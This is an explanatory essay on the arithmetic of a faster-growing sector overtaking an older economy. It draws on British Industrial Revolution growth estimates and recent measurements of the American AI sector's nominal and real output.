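# How a Fast-Growing New Sector Overtakes an Old Economy, and When AI Might Do So

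## What it means for a new sector to overtake an old economy

Every economy combines activities that grow at different speeds. If one outgrows the rest for long enough, it becomes most of the economy, and the whole economy then grows at roughly that activity's rate. Economists use this mechanism to explain how industry came to dominate farming countries, and some now ask whether AI will do the same to the industrial economy. The fast-growing part is the new sector, and everything else is the old economy. A growth mode is a long period in which the whole economy grows at one typical rate, as it did under foraging, farming and industry.

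### The measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a year. A country whose only finished product is a million loaves of bread at $3 each has a GDP of $3 million. *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, argues that spending on AI computing power clearly belongs in GDP because people buy and sell that computing power in a market.

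Value added is what a sector sells minus what it buys from other sectors. A baker who turns $1 of flour into a $3 loaf adds $2. The value added of all sectors sums to GDP, and the flour is counted only once. A sector's share is its value added divided by GDP, so a sector that adds $10 billion in a $100 billion economy has a share of 10 per cent. For earlier centuries, historians often have better counts of workers than of output, but a sector's share of employment can differ a good deal from its share of output.

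Nominal growth is growth in money terms, while real growth removes price changes and adjusts for quality. If a firm sells ten times as much AI output at a tenth of the price, its nominal sales don't change but its real output grows tenfold. The two rates are rarely as far apart as they are in AI. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that the American AI sector grew by about 145 per cent in nominal terms in 2025 and by more than 2,600 per cent in real terms.

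Doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. At modest rates, the doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, so an economy growing at 2 per cent a year doubles in about 35 years. The shortcut fails at high rates. A quantity growing at 145 per cent a year doubles roughly every nine months, but the shortcut gives about six.

The growth gap is the new sector's growth rate minus the old economy's, both expressed as continuous rates (the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor). If the new sector grows by 4 per cent a year and the old economy by 1 per cent, the gap is about 2.9 percentage points.

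### How the total speeds up while each sector keeps its pace

Total growth is an average of the sectors' growth rates, in which each sector's weight is its share:

total growth = share × new-sector growth + (1 − share) × old-economy growth

In his *Editor's Introduction* to a volume on the British Industrial Revolution, the economic historian Mokyr considers an economy in which a modern sector starts with a tenth of output and grows at 4 per cent a year, while a traditional sector grows at 1 per cent. Total growth starts at 1.3 per cent and reaches 1.39 per cent after ten years. The modern sector has 21 per cent of output after thirty years and about a third after fifty. The two sectors reach equal size after about 75 years with annual compounding (Mokyr gives seventy-four), when total growth is 2.5 per cent. Total growth nearly doubles because the modern sector's share of output rises, although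 neither sector's growth rate changes.

The result in this example depends on the modern sector continuing to grow at 4 per cent as it gets larger. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) that processes that outpace the economy almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. To take over, a sector also has to keep growing in value as well as in quantity. The real output of computer chips grew enormously for decades, but Korinek and McKelvey note that their share of GDP stayed modest and fairly stable because each generation of chips was so much cheaper for the same performance.

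### Farming among foragers, industry among farmers

A faster-growing activity has taken over twice in history, and Hanson describes both cases in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Over some two million years of hunting and gathering, the human population rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million, doubling on average every quarter of a million years. About 10,000 years ago a few people settled down to farm, and the farming population then doubled about every 900 years. Curves that Hanson had earlier fitted to the data place the changeover near 5000 BC.

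A population that doubles every 900 years grows only tenfold in three thousand years, so a handful of farming villages could not have become the majority in that time through births at that rate alone. Either the first farmers were already numerous, or they multiplied faster early on, or many foragers took up farming.

The figures for this period are also indirect. Nobody recorded output in 5000 BC, so the economic historian Brad De Long derived it from population estimates, reasoning that consumption per head had stayed roughly constant for most of history. This describes a Malthusian economy, in which living standards stay flat because population growth on limited land absorbs gains in output.

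The second case is far better documented. Within the past few centuries, the doubling time of world output fell from about 900 years to about 15. The change began in a few British industries, in a period that historians usually date from 1760 to 1830. Cotton output grew by 1.4 per cent a year before 1760 and by 7.6 per cent a year between 1760 and 1800, while growth in iron output rose from 0.6 to 4.1 per cent. Growth in linen, a traditional industry, rose only from 1.25 to 1.44 per cent. The traditional economy probably made up close to 90 per cent of British output in 1760, so its slow growth held down the overall rate. The historian Nicholas Crafts estimates, in figures that Mokyr reproduces, that income per head grew by only 0.17 per cent a year from 1760 to 1800 and 0.52 per cent from 1800 to 1830, then by 1.98 per cent over the next four decades.

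Mokyr (1997) writes in *Are We Living in the Middle of an Industrial Revolution?* that the modern sector employed perhaps a tenth of British workers as late as 1830. Much of the country had few or no factories. Real wages rose little until the mid-1840s, two generations after the first great inventions. Rapid population growth, wars and bad harvests also held wages down, so the small size of the modern sector explains only part of that delay.

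Historians disagree about where to draw the line between the two sectors. Peter Temin used export records to argue that progress reached many small industries, including glass, brewing, buttons and soap. If so, the modern sector started larger than cotton and iron alone, and grew more slowly on average. The sectors also helped each other. Better transport allowed cheaper buildings by carrying bricks across Britain, and gas lighting let craftsmen work longer hours. Some of the old economy also modernised, so part of the new sector's growth came from converting existing trades. Mokyr accepts all this but still finds the split useful, because a fast-growing sector adds little to total growth while it is small.

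### Where the idea came from

The economist W. Arthur Lewis set out the classic model of a two-sector economy in *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (1954). He described poor countries as mostly subsistence economies with "tiny islands" of capitalist employment. This capitalist sector expands as its owners reinvest profits and hire surplus labour, meaning workers who can leave the old economy with little or no loss of its output. Lewis wanted to know how a country that saves 4 or 5 per cent of its income comes to save 12 or 15 per cent. His answer was that most saving comes from profits, so the national saving rate rises as the sector that earns profits becomes a larger part of the economy, even if nobody becomes thriftier.

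In the 1990s growth theorists tried to explain why the modern sector appears at all. In *Early Development*, Goodfriend and McDermott (1995) proposed that a growing population permits more specialisation, which eventually sets off industrial growth. In their model, each household begins with a primitive way of producing what it consumes, and a modern sector opens beside it only when the population is large enough to sustain one. In *Malthus to Solow*, Hansen and Prescott (1998) modelled an economy with two ways to make the same good, one that needs land and one that does not. At first only the land-using method is profitable. As knowledge accumulates, the other becomes profitable, draws in workers and capital, and ends up with nearly all of both.

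Hanson (1998) applied the question to all of human history. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short message sent to a mailing list in June 1998, Hanson proposed that world growth had been a sequence of exponential modes and that a faster one might begin within about fifty years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. The full paper followed that September, with revisions into 2000. David Roodman, who later modelled the same history in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, credits Hanson as the first to study output, rather than population, over so long a span. Hanson's modes are curves fitted to data with very few transitions. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* points to a rival reading in which growth accelerated continuously and no distinct new mode emerged. The distinction matters for forecasting because, if the modes are real, the next one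 may already exist as a small sector growing at close to its eventual rate, and forecasters can look for it.

### Why AI revived it

Hanson expected machine intelligence to start the next growth mode because human labour is the one input that is scarce everywhere. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Farming, mining, energy and construction each account for only a small percentage of economic activity, so even a spectacular advance in one of them would add little to total output. A machine that could replace workers in general would affect all these sectors at once.

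This was speculation for years, but there is now an AI sector to measure. Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all American data centres and AI laboratories stand on an island, which buys electricity and labour from the mainland and sells AI services back. They put the island's GDP at about $250 billion in 2025, close to the revenue of the US passenger airlines. This figure excludes wages, which they subtract as an import. Including wages, as ordinary value added does, would raise it to about $262 billion. Their argument for treating AI differently from chips or the internet is similar to Hanson's. Those technologies made human workers more productive, so their gains depended on human time and attention, whereas AI could eventually replace the workers.

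Forecasters disagree about how much that would speed up the economy. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, infers from standard data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Others expect only a small addition to ordinary growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* applied published estimates from nine sources to US GDP and got projections that were nearly a quadrillion dollars apart by 2035. The industrial precedent alone cannot settle the matter. The economic historian Joel Mokyr warned in 1997 that historical analogies "often mislead as much as they instruct", especially about technology.

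### Three events that are easy to confuse

People who say that a new sector "takes over" may mean any of three things, and decades can separate them.

In one sense, a new sector overtakes an old economy when it becomes visible in growth figures, moving total growth outside its usual range by more than ordinary fluctuations would explain. In Mokyr's example, the first ten years add 0.09 percentage points to annual growth, which is too little to distinguish from normal variation between years. For AI, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) tests twelve indicators. The researchers simulate how each would vary if it kept to its pre-2020 behaviour, and count a reading in the top 5 per cent of that range as strong evidence of a transformation. In July 2026 they rated output growth neutral, near its historical average. Capital's share of income reached the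 "strong" category, but it was continuing an old upward trend, and the lab saw no decisive evidence overall. A sector can also grow quickly and not show up clearly in these figures, because official statistics spread AI across many industries and falling prices hold down its money value.

Another event is the new sector's share of value added rising above 50 per cent. This is a natural meaning of "dominates", though nothing changes suddenly at that point. In Mokyr's example, total growth is midway between the two sectors' growth rates when the share is half. The date may be quite different if the share is measured by workers instead of value added.

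The old economy may also shrink in absolute terms, though in Mokyr's example it never does. By the time the modern sector matches it in size, the traditional sector is twice as large as it was at the start and still growing. Britain followed that pattern in the first half of the nineteenth century, when manufacturing, mining and building grew at about 3.6 per cent a year and farming, forestry and fishing grew at 1.5 per cent. An old economy can therefore lose share without dying out. For its output to fall, there must be a further cause, such as the new sector taking land, workers or customers that the old economy cannot do without. Farmers and foragers competed for land and labour in this way. If such competition is fierce, the old economy can start to shrink well before the new sector reaches half of output. The old economy can also lose most of its workers while its output keeps rising,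 so anyone forecasting how long it will last has to specify whether they mean its output or its workforce.

### The steps of an estimate

An estimate of these dates for AI starts with simple arithmetic and then tests the assumptions behind it, in this order:

1. Calculate from a starting share and a growth gap when the new sector shows up in total output and when it passes half.
2. Measure the AI sector's present size and growth, in nominal and real terms.
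3. Choose how the outputs of the two sectors combine, which depends on how easily one replaces the other.
4. Model the switch from farming on fixed land to industry, the best-documented precedent.
5. Work out where the new sector gets its labour, and what happens to wages when surplus labour runs out.
6. Check what else it must take from the old economy.
7. Judge the likely speed from how fast workers left farming in the past.
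8. Estimate how long older ways of living survive beside newer ones.
9. Model a machine economy, in which AI systems, robots, factories and mines produce more of themselves with little human labour.
10. Project AI's share, and look for the signs that distinguish a takeover from a boom.

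## Calculating when a fast-growing sector shows up in total output

Suppose the new sector and the old economy each grow at a constant rate and neither affects the other. This is a simplification, because real sectors trade with each other and compete for workers and materials. But it means the new sector's starting share and the two growth rates are enough to calculate when the sector will reach any given share of total output.

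### The formulas

Let r stand for the new sector's output divided by the old economy's output. A sector with a tenth of the total has r = 1/9, because the old economy produces the other nine tenths. If g is the growth gap and r₀ is the ratio at the start, then after t years

r = r₀ × e^(g × t)

The ratio grows exponentially, at a rate equal to the growth gap. The share follows from it:

share = r / (1 + r)

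While r is small, the share is almost the same as r and grows just as fast. It can never pass 100 per cent, so it flattens out as r becomes large. The share therefore follows an S-shaped, or logistic, curve that is steepest where the share is one half.

Solving for time gives the date at which the new sector reaches any chosen share:

t = ln(target r / r₀) / g

For a share of one half, the target r is 1. To go from 10 per cent to 90 per cent, r has to rise from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase. This takes ln 81 / g years, or about 4.4 divided by the growth gap, however small the sector was at first. In Mokyr's example, where the gap is about 2.9 percentage points, it takes 150 years.

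The formula for total growth can also take a more useful form:

total growth = old-economy growth + share × (new-sector growth − old-economy growth)

The last term is the lift that the new sector gives to total growth. It is proportional to the share, so at first it grows exponentially, as the share does. The formula is exact for a single year's growth if it uses the share at the start of that year and ordinary yearly percentage growth rates.

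### A sector that doubles every year

Suppose a new sector produces 0.1 per cent of output and doubles every year, while the old economy grows at 3 per cent. The difference between their continuous growth rates is ln 2 − ln 1.03, or about 0.66 a year. At the start, the new sector adds about a tenth of a percentage point to total growth. After 3.5 years, its share is just over 1 per cent, and total output grows by 4 per cent over the next twelve months instead of 3. The sector adds about two points to growth a year later, and nearly four the year after that.

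The new sector reaches half of total output once the ratio of its output to the old sector's has risen 999-fold, which takes ln 999 / 0.66, or 10.4 years. By then, total output is growing at more than 50 per cent a year. The new sector's share takes 6.6 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent.

The next table shows the same calculation for a slower-growing and a faster-growing sector. Both start at 0.1 per cent of output, and the old economy again grows at 3 per cent.

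| New sector's doubling time | Growth gap (continuous, per year) | Adds one point to yearly growth | Reaches half of output | Goes from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 0.109 | after 41 years | after 63 years | in 40 years |
| One year | 0.664 | after 3.5 years | after 10.4 years | in 6.6 years |
| One month | 8.29 | in the first year | after 10 months | in 6.4 months |

If the new sector doubled every month, yearly statistics would come too late to give warning, because by the end of the first year the sector would be about four times the size of the old economy.

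The starting share has a weak effect on these dates because it enters through a logarithm. If the sector that doubles yearly began at 0.01 per cent of output instead of 0.1, it would reach half after 13.9 years instead of 10.4, so a tenfold error in the starting share shifts the date by three and a half years. The growth gap has a much stronger effect because it divides the whole expression. If the sector began at 0.1 per cent but doubled every two years instead of every year, it would reach half after 21.8 years.

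Slow takeovers are harder to date because the gap between the two sectors' growth rates is small, so a small error in either rate is a large part of it. If the traditional sector in Mokyr's example grew at 1.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the two sectors would reach equal size after 90 years instead of 75. A tenfold error in the starting share also shifts the date by more years when the gap is small. For the sector with a five-year doubling time, the shift is 21 years.

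### How large a lift has to be before anyone can see it

Recessions, harvests, wars and errors in the statistics all move yearly growth up and down, and these swings can hide a new sector's lift.

Let σ be the standard deviation of yearly growth, which measures the size of a typical swing. If the swings follow a bell curve, growth exceeds its average by more than 2σ in about one year in forty by chance alone, so 2σ is a reasonable threshold for a single year. Averaging over n years cancels part of the noise and lowers the threshold to about 2σ divided by the square root of n. If σ is 2 percentage points, growth has to exceed its average by 4 points in a single year, but by only 1.3 points over ten years. Averaging helps less if good and bad years come in runs.

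For the sector that doubles yearly, the choice of threshold hardly matters, because the sector raises total growth by one percentage point after 3.5 years and by four after 5.7. The sector that doubles every five years reaches the same thresholds sixteen years apart, after 41 and 57 years. Long averages therefore work for slow takeovers, but in the fast case the new sector would make up about half of output by the time a ten-year average was complete.

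British history gives an idea of how noisy growth rates can be. Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010), in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, built the first yearly series of British GDP for that period. Between 1761 and 1832 their series peaks about every three years, so even the growth rate for a whole generation depends on the start and end years. GDP per head grew by 0.25 per cent a year from 1801 to 1830, but by 0.42 per cent a year from the 1801–10 average to the 1830–39 average. That difference of 0.17 percentage points is almost twice the 0.09 points that the modern sector in Mokyr's example adds to growth in its first decade.

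### What happened to British growth after 1760

Economic historians once believed that British growth rose sharply in the late eighteenth century. In the 1960s Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that income per head grew by 1.61 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830. Crafts later estimated 0.52 per cent, about a third of that rate. According to Harley (2019), in *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium*, Crafts in the late 1970s and Harley in the early 1980s independently found that growth was slower. They published a joint restatement in 1992, and historians now call their position the Crafts–Harley view.

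Part of the revision came from correcting a mistake about shares. Walther Hoffmann's 1955 index of industrial output covered industries that made up only 56 per cent of the total, and he scaled up all their weights proportionally to reach 100 per cent. This nearly doubled the influence of cotton and iron, which grew far faster than the rest. Harley and Crafts scaled up only the weights of the other industries in the index. An error in a sector's share has little effect on the date of a takeover but a large effect on estimates of total growth, because the sector's lift to growth is proportional to its share.

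The table gives growth in per cent a year. The Crafts–Harley figures are those that Broadberry and van Leeuwen reproduce beside their own.

| Period | GDP (Crafts–Harley) | Industry (Crafts–Harley) | GDP (Broadberry and van Leeuwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.64 | 1.29 | 0.81 |
| 1780–1801 | 1.38 | 1.96 | 1.54 |
| 1801–1830 | 1.90 | 2.78 | 1.69 |

In the first twenty years of the Industrial Revolution, as conventionally dated, the Crafts–Harley figures show total growth slightly lower than before, even though industrial growth had nearly doubled. In their series, agricultural growth slowed to 0.13 per cent a year, which was enough to offset the faster growth in industry. Broadberry and van Leeuwen find no such slowdown in farming, and in their figures total growth rises a little then.

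Meanwhile, Britain's consumption of raw cotton rose by 10.8 per cent a year from 1780 to 1800 and by 5.4 per cent a year from 1800 to 1840, according to figures Mokyr cites. Suppose that cotton made up half a per cent of British output in 1760, that it grew at the 7.6 per cent a year Crafts estimates for 1760–1800, and that everything else grew at 1 per cent. Cotton would have added 0.03 percentage points to total growth in 1760, about 0.1 in 1780 and about 0.4 in 1800. Even the last figure is too high, because it uses the 1760 price of cotton cloth, which later fell sharply.

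The other modern industries also stayed small for a long time. Harley estimates that value added in all textiles never exceeded about 15 per cent of British national income. Crafts (2014) reports in *Industrialization* that textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4 per cent of workers in 1851, fewer than domestic service and distribution. Steam power spread slowly because the early low-pressure engines burned so much coal. Its contribution to productivity growth was trivial before 1830 and did not peak until the third quarter of the nineteenth century, nearly a hundred years after James Watt's patent.

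### How well the arithmetic fits Britain

Mokyr judges that the two-sector example fits the British record rather well. It does fit the long delay before total growth picked up, but its modern sector expands too fast. Estimates by the economic historian McCloskey, which Mokyr also cites, imply that the traditional economy averaged 79 per cent of the total between 1780 and 1860. If the example starts in 1760, its traditional sector averages only about 60 per cent over the same period.

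A growth gap of about 1.4 percentage points instead of 2.9 would match McCloskey's average. At that pace, the modern sector would have reached half of output only around 1917. Falling prices explain some of the difference. In Broadberry and van Leeuwen's figures, industry as a whole had a slightly smaller share of GDP in 1841 than in 1700, even though its real output had grown faster than that of farming or services.

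A more serious weakness of the constant-rate model is that total growth speeds up only because the mix of sectors changes, whereas in Britain the sectors themselves sped up. Between 1760–1780 and 1801–1830, on the Crafts–Harley figures, yearly growth rose from 0.13 to 1.18 per cent in agriculture, from 1.29 to 2.78 in industry and from 0.77 to 1.68 in services. With the three sectors held at their 1801 weights throughout, total growth still rises from 0.74 to 1.88 per cent, which is nearly all of the recorded increase. The growing share of cotton and iron within industry explains some of industry's acceleration, but it cannot explain why agriculture and services, which made up two-thirds of the economy, grew faster.

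Population growth explains a good deal of the acceleration in GDP growth. The British population grew by 0.62 per cent a year in 1760–1780 and 1.43 per cent a year in 1801–1830, and more people grew more food, built more houses and hired more servants. After subtracting population growth from GDP growth, we find that income per head grew by roughly zero in the first period and half a per cent a year in the second. The share formulas therefore explain why two generations of very rapid growth in cotton and iron had so little effect on total output, but they explain much less of the acceleration that did take place.

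### Whether anyone could have seen it

Even with modern methods and six centuries of data, economists have trouble dating the break in growth. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2022) used wages, population and land rents to estimate English productivity, the output from a given amount of land, labour and capital, between 1250 and 1860. They found no productivity growth before 1600, growth of about 3 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1760, and about 4 per cent a decade after that. Plausible values run from 1 to 4 per cent for the earlier period of growth and from 2 to 7 per cent for the later one, so the ranges overlap heavily. Temporary shocks typically moved productivity by 4 per cent from one decade to the next, as much as a decade's growth. They set the date of the second break at 1760 in advance instead of estimating it, partly because figures for capital begin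 then.

Statistical tests on industrial output alone have not settled the argument either. Crafts and two co-authors held that the underlying trend in industrial output shifted randomly between 1700 and 1913. Greasley and Oxley defended their challenge to that account in *Endogenous Growth, Trend Output, and the Industrial Revolution* (2009).

People who looked at the factories directly noticed much sooner. In 1814, when the economy-wide effects were still hard to find, the Scottish merchant and statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote that the progress of British manufactures over the previous thirty years exceeded "all credibility". But nobody could tell from the factories whether the growth would last. Mokyr points out that some political economists of the time expected it to be temporary, mostly for theoretical reasons. In a slow takeover, then, a forecaster learns more from measuring the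 new sector than from watching GDP, but still has to judge how long that sector will keep outgrowing the rest of the economy.

### The dispute over the Crafts–Harley estimates

Some critics accept national accounts as the right tool but dispute the numbers. Javier Cuenca argued that cotton prices fell faster after 1770 than Crafts and Harley had assumed, so the industry's real output must have grown faster. His revision raises estimated industrial growth in the last three decades of the eighteenth century from 1.27 to 2.61 per cent a year. Crafts and Harley questioned his price series and replied that his figures imply an implausibly large cotton industry in 1770.

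Even if Cuenca is right, GDP grew by only about 1.4 per cent a year between 1760 and 1801, compared with about 1 per cent on Crafts's figures. The difference is small in any one year, but over four decades it leaves GDP 75 per cent higher instead of 49 per cent higher. Population grew by about 40 per cent in the same period, so income per head would have risen by about 25 per cent on Cuenca's figures and by only about 6 per cent on Crafts's.

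Berg and Hudson (1990), in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution*, object to the whole approach and conclude that its estimates probably understate growth. Crafts's sample leaves out industries including food processing, distilling, metal wares, furniture, chemicals and engineering. Small firms left few records, so the growth of trades with many small workshops is easy to miss. The sector weights are based on counts of occupations in burial records, which contain little information about women's and children's work, and the scholar who compiled those counts warned that the totals for large groups could be wrong by as much as 60 per cent. The figures also tend to miss new products and improvements in quality.

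The weighted average limits how much such gaps can matter. If a fifth of the economy grew one percentage point a year faster than Crafts assumed, total growth would be 0.2 points higher. Raising his estimate for 1800–1830 from 0.52 per cent a year to Deane and Cole's 1.61 would require that fifth to have grown more than five points a year faster than he assumed. Omissions of a plausible size could raise the estimates noticeably, but not enough to restore the old picture of a sudden leap.

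Their objection to the two-sector split is harder to answer with better data. Cotton manufacturers ran steam-powered spinning mills while employing large numbers of hand weavers who worked at home, often long after power looms were available. Woollen artisans in West Yorkshire jointly built mills for some processes and did the rest by hand. In Warrington, Peter Stubs kept an inn, brewed beer and made files, using the dregs from the beer barrels to strengthen the steel. How a historian classifies such businesses affects both the starting share and the growth gap. New technology and fast growth also did not always go together. Paper-making mechanised but grew slowly, while coal mining grew at a respectable rate with manual methods.

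Berg and Hudson also argue that national totals hide takeovers within regions. British output of wool textiles rose by 150 per cent over the eighteenth century, which looks unremarkable, but Yorkshire's share rose from about 20 per cent to about 60 per cent. Yorkshire's output must therefore have grown about seven and a half times, while output in the rest of the country rose by only a quarter. On average, Yorkshire's output grew about 1.8 percentage points a year faster over the century. People living in Yorkshire or in the declining wool districts would have seen a transformation that the national figure doesn't show.

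Berg and Hudson's broadest claim is that changes in national growth rates are the wrong evidence for an industrial revolution. They cite Crafts's comparison of industrial output in seven European countries, in which only Britain and Hungary had a long period of rising trend growth while they industrialised. Germany and Russia did not, although other evidence shows that both changed rapidly. Berg and Hudson argue that either the estimates are poor or trend growth is a poor indicator of an industrial revolution.

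Later research has revised the estimates but not overturned them. Crafts had assumed that commerce grew in line with national income after 1801, which was one of the weakest parts of the earlier work. Broadberry and van Leeuwen replaced this assumption with direct measures of distribution, transport and finance. They estimate that GDP grew by 1.04 per cent a year from 1700 to 1830, compared with 1.06 per cent in the Crafts–Harley series. Their estimate is only partly an independent check, because their industrial weights are close to those that Berg and Hudson criticised.

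Historians have since found that Britain was already considerably more industrial in the mid-eighteenth century than they assumed in the 1980s, especially once they count women's work. In a second 2014 paper, Crafts accepts that output per industrial worker must have grown faster than the first revisions suggested, since fewer workers joined industry later. He finds that the Crafts–Harley view of total growth still holds in most important respects. In the formulas, a larger industrial sector at the start, with much the same output growth afterwards, means that part of the sector's rise came before the period in which historians had looked for it.

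## Measuring the size and growth of the AI sector

When a new sector overtakes the old economy depends on its starting share and, far more, on how much faster it grows. No statistical agency publishes either number for AI, so anyone estimating them has to decide which activities to count. Depending on that choice, the AI sector grew by about 20 per cent in a recent year or by more than 2,600 per cent.

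### Four ways to draw the boundary

Revenue is the easiest measure of the AI sector to find. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts the combined revenue of the Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud businesses at about $350 billion over four quarters, growing at well over 20 per cent a year. Most of that money probably still came from conventional services such as web hosting and databases. Adding up companies' revenues also counts the same computing twice. If a subscriber pays an AI company $20 and the company pays $12 of it to a cloud provider, their revenues sum to $32, although the subscriber bought only $20 of service. Revenue also leaves out free chatbots and the data centres that firms such as Meta run for their own products.

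Value added avoids the double count, but the official industries are too broad. Carpinelli and colleagues found that computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design together added about 0.5 percentage points to American growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second. About half of this came from systems design, which employs many human programmers and consultants. The same figures omit AI work inside banks, retailers and other firms. When businesses buy AI services, AI's share of GDP can also rise while GDP stays the same. If a carmaker buys them, for example, the AI firm's value added rises and the carmaker's falls by the same amount, unless the carmaker sells more or saves on something else.

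Investment in data centres and chips is large and well documented, but it measures what firms spend on building the sector rather than the sector's output. Some of that money goes to chip factories and data centres outside the United States. GDP counts a chip when a firm buys it and later counts the services it produces, without deducting depreciation. A sector whose equipment becomes obsolete within a few years therefore looks larger in GDP than it would if the cost of replacing that equipment were subtracted.

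Quality-adjusted output is meant to measure what AI systems can do rather than what people pay for them. It accounts for free services and falling prices, but it depends on a judgement about how much better one model is than another.

| Measure | Size | Yearly growth | Counts too much | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the three largest public clouds | about $350 billion | well over 20% | conventional services; computing that AI firms resell | free services; private data centres |
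| Value added of the AI "island" | $251 billion in 2025 | 145% | training that may never pay off | AI work outside data centres and laboratories |
| Capital spending of large technology firms | $245 billion in 2024; forecasts of $300–350 billion for 2025 | 22–43% | imported chips; sites abroad | wages of AI researchers; services sold |
| Quality-adjusted output of the island | an index, with no market value | about 2,660% | benchmark gains that users do not value | abilities that benchmarks miss |

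The measures differ much less in size than in growth rate. Suppose American GDP is about $31 trillion and grows by 5 per cent a year in nominal terms. If growth rates stay constant, AI would reach half of GDP in under six years on the island's figures. Cloud revenue growing at 25 per cent a year would take about 26 years to reach that share, even though it starts from a larger base.

### Korinek and McKelvey's island, step by step

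Korinek and McKelvey define their island by computation, so it includes data centres and AI laboratories regardless of which industry the official accounts place them in. The island imports chips, buildings, electricity and labour. Chips and buildings also count as investment, so their import and investment entries cancel. Training a model counts as investment because the finished model is an asset that yields services later. National accounts already treat research and development in much the same way.

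Few firms disclose how much computing they do, so Korinek and McKelvey use projections of data-centre power use, the mix of installed chips and each chip's rated power to estimate how many hours each type of chip ran. They convert the total into the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. By this measure, American AI computing rose from 1.1 million H100s in 2023 to 3.4 million in 2024 and 10.7 million in 2025.

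Next they multiply the hours by the lowest contract price for renting each type of chip, which gives yearly spending on AI computing of $37 billion, $90 billion and $219 billion. Many firms own their chips, so few of these payments appear in any company's accounts, but the method values the use of the chips as if the firms had rented them. A second estimate, based on worldwide chip sales, shows spending growing by 166 per cent in 2025, compared with 142 per cent for the American figure.

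They then assign half of the computing to training and half to inference, which means running finished models for users. They count training at cost, but count inference at 1.5 times its computing cost because AI companies charge for their models and software as well as for the chips. Finally, they subtract imports to get nominal AI GDP.

| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
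| Training | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| AI services | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Less electricity | 2.3 | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| Less labour | 1.9 | 4.7 | 11.3 |
| **Nominal AI GDP** | **41.9** | **102.5** | **250.7** |

The total grew by about 145 per cent each year and reached roughly 0.8 per cent of American GDP in 2025. More than two-fifths of it is training, which no customer has bought yet and whose value depends on what the models later earn.

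The last step is to convert spending into quality-adjusted output. For inference, Korinek and McKelvey use prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and follow the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance. The price per token, roughly a word fragment, fell by about 97 per cent a year, but answers became 2.2 times longer each year. The effective price of an answer therefore fell by 94 per cent a year, and a dollar bought about 16 times as much as a year earlier. Since spending on inference grew 2.4-fold, its quality-adjusted output grew about 39-fold.

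For training, the amount of physical computing tripled each year. Better algorithms also cut the computing needed to reach a given performance by about two-thirds a year, so quality-adjusted training output grew about ninefold. Imported inputs grew more slowly than either output, and real AI GDP rose by 2,600 per cent in 2024 and 2,658 per cent in 2025. Better algorithms contributed more to the growth of output than new data centres or faster chips did, according to Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*

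### Which growth rate belongs in a share

In 2025 the money value of the island's output grew by 145 per cent and its volume grew by 2,658 per cent. Falling prices account for the whole difference, so the average price must have fallen by about 91 per cent.

A share of GDP is one sum of money divided by another, so the calculation needs the nominal growth rate. The real rate gives absurd results. At 2023 prices, the island's 2025 output would be worth $31 trillion, more than the entire American economy's output at those prices. With the real rate, the formula would also have put AI at half of GDP by about the end of 2026.

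The real rate is useful for measuring how much a sector adds to real GDP growth, which weights each sector's real growth by its share of money value. But when prices collapse this fast, the result depends heavily on which year's prices are used for the weights. The island's extra output would have added about nine percentage points to American growth in 2025 at 2024 prices, but less than one at 2025 prices. Korinek and McKelvey put the boost at four points at most, and only if every improvement in AI passed straight into finished goods and services. Official statisticians do not adjust AI prices on this scale, so their growth figures cannot be used to test the estimate.

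Computer chips followed the same pattern for decades. As prices fell, buyers bought more chips, but not enough to raise chips' share of GDP by much. The official price index also understated how much chips improved. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel showed in 2018 that manufacturers had begun to leave the list prices of existing chips unchanged as they introduced better ones. An index that followed each chip's price therefore recorded little of the improvement.

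Korinek and McKelvey expect this pattern to change if AI begins to replace workers. Competition pushes prices down when customers compare a new model with last year's, but customers choosing between AI and an employee compare the price of AI with a wage. The price of AI might then fall more slowly or even rise, and more of the growth in volume would become growth in money value.

That argument requires AI capacity to stay scarce. If capacity were plentiful, rival sellers would keep undercutting one another however high wages were. Hardware is scarce now. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) notes that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, after decades of decline. But a shortage of chips can raise their prices whether or not AI is replacing workers, so the price rise is weak evidence that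 the expected change has begun.

### How much the weak assumptions matter

The price index for inference is the least certain part of the estimate. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) matched 21,024 posted prices to a scale of model ability fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. It found that the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a plausible range of roughly 10 to 59 per cent, but did not fall between January and July 2026. If the price fell by 40 per cent in 2025, the 2.4-fold rise in spending would mean that inference output grew fourfold that year instead of 39-fold.

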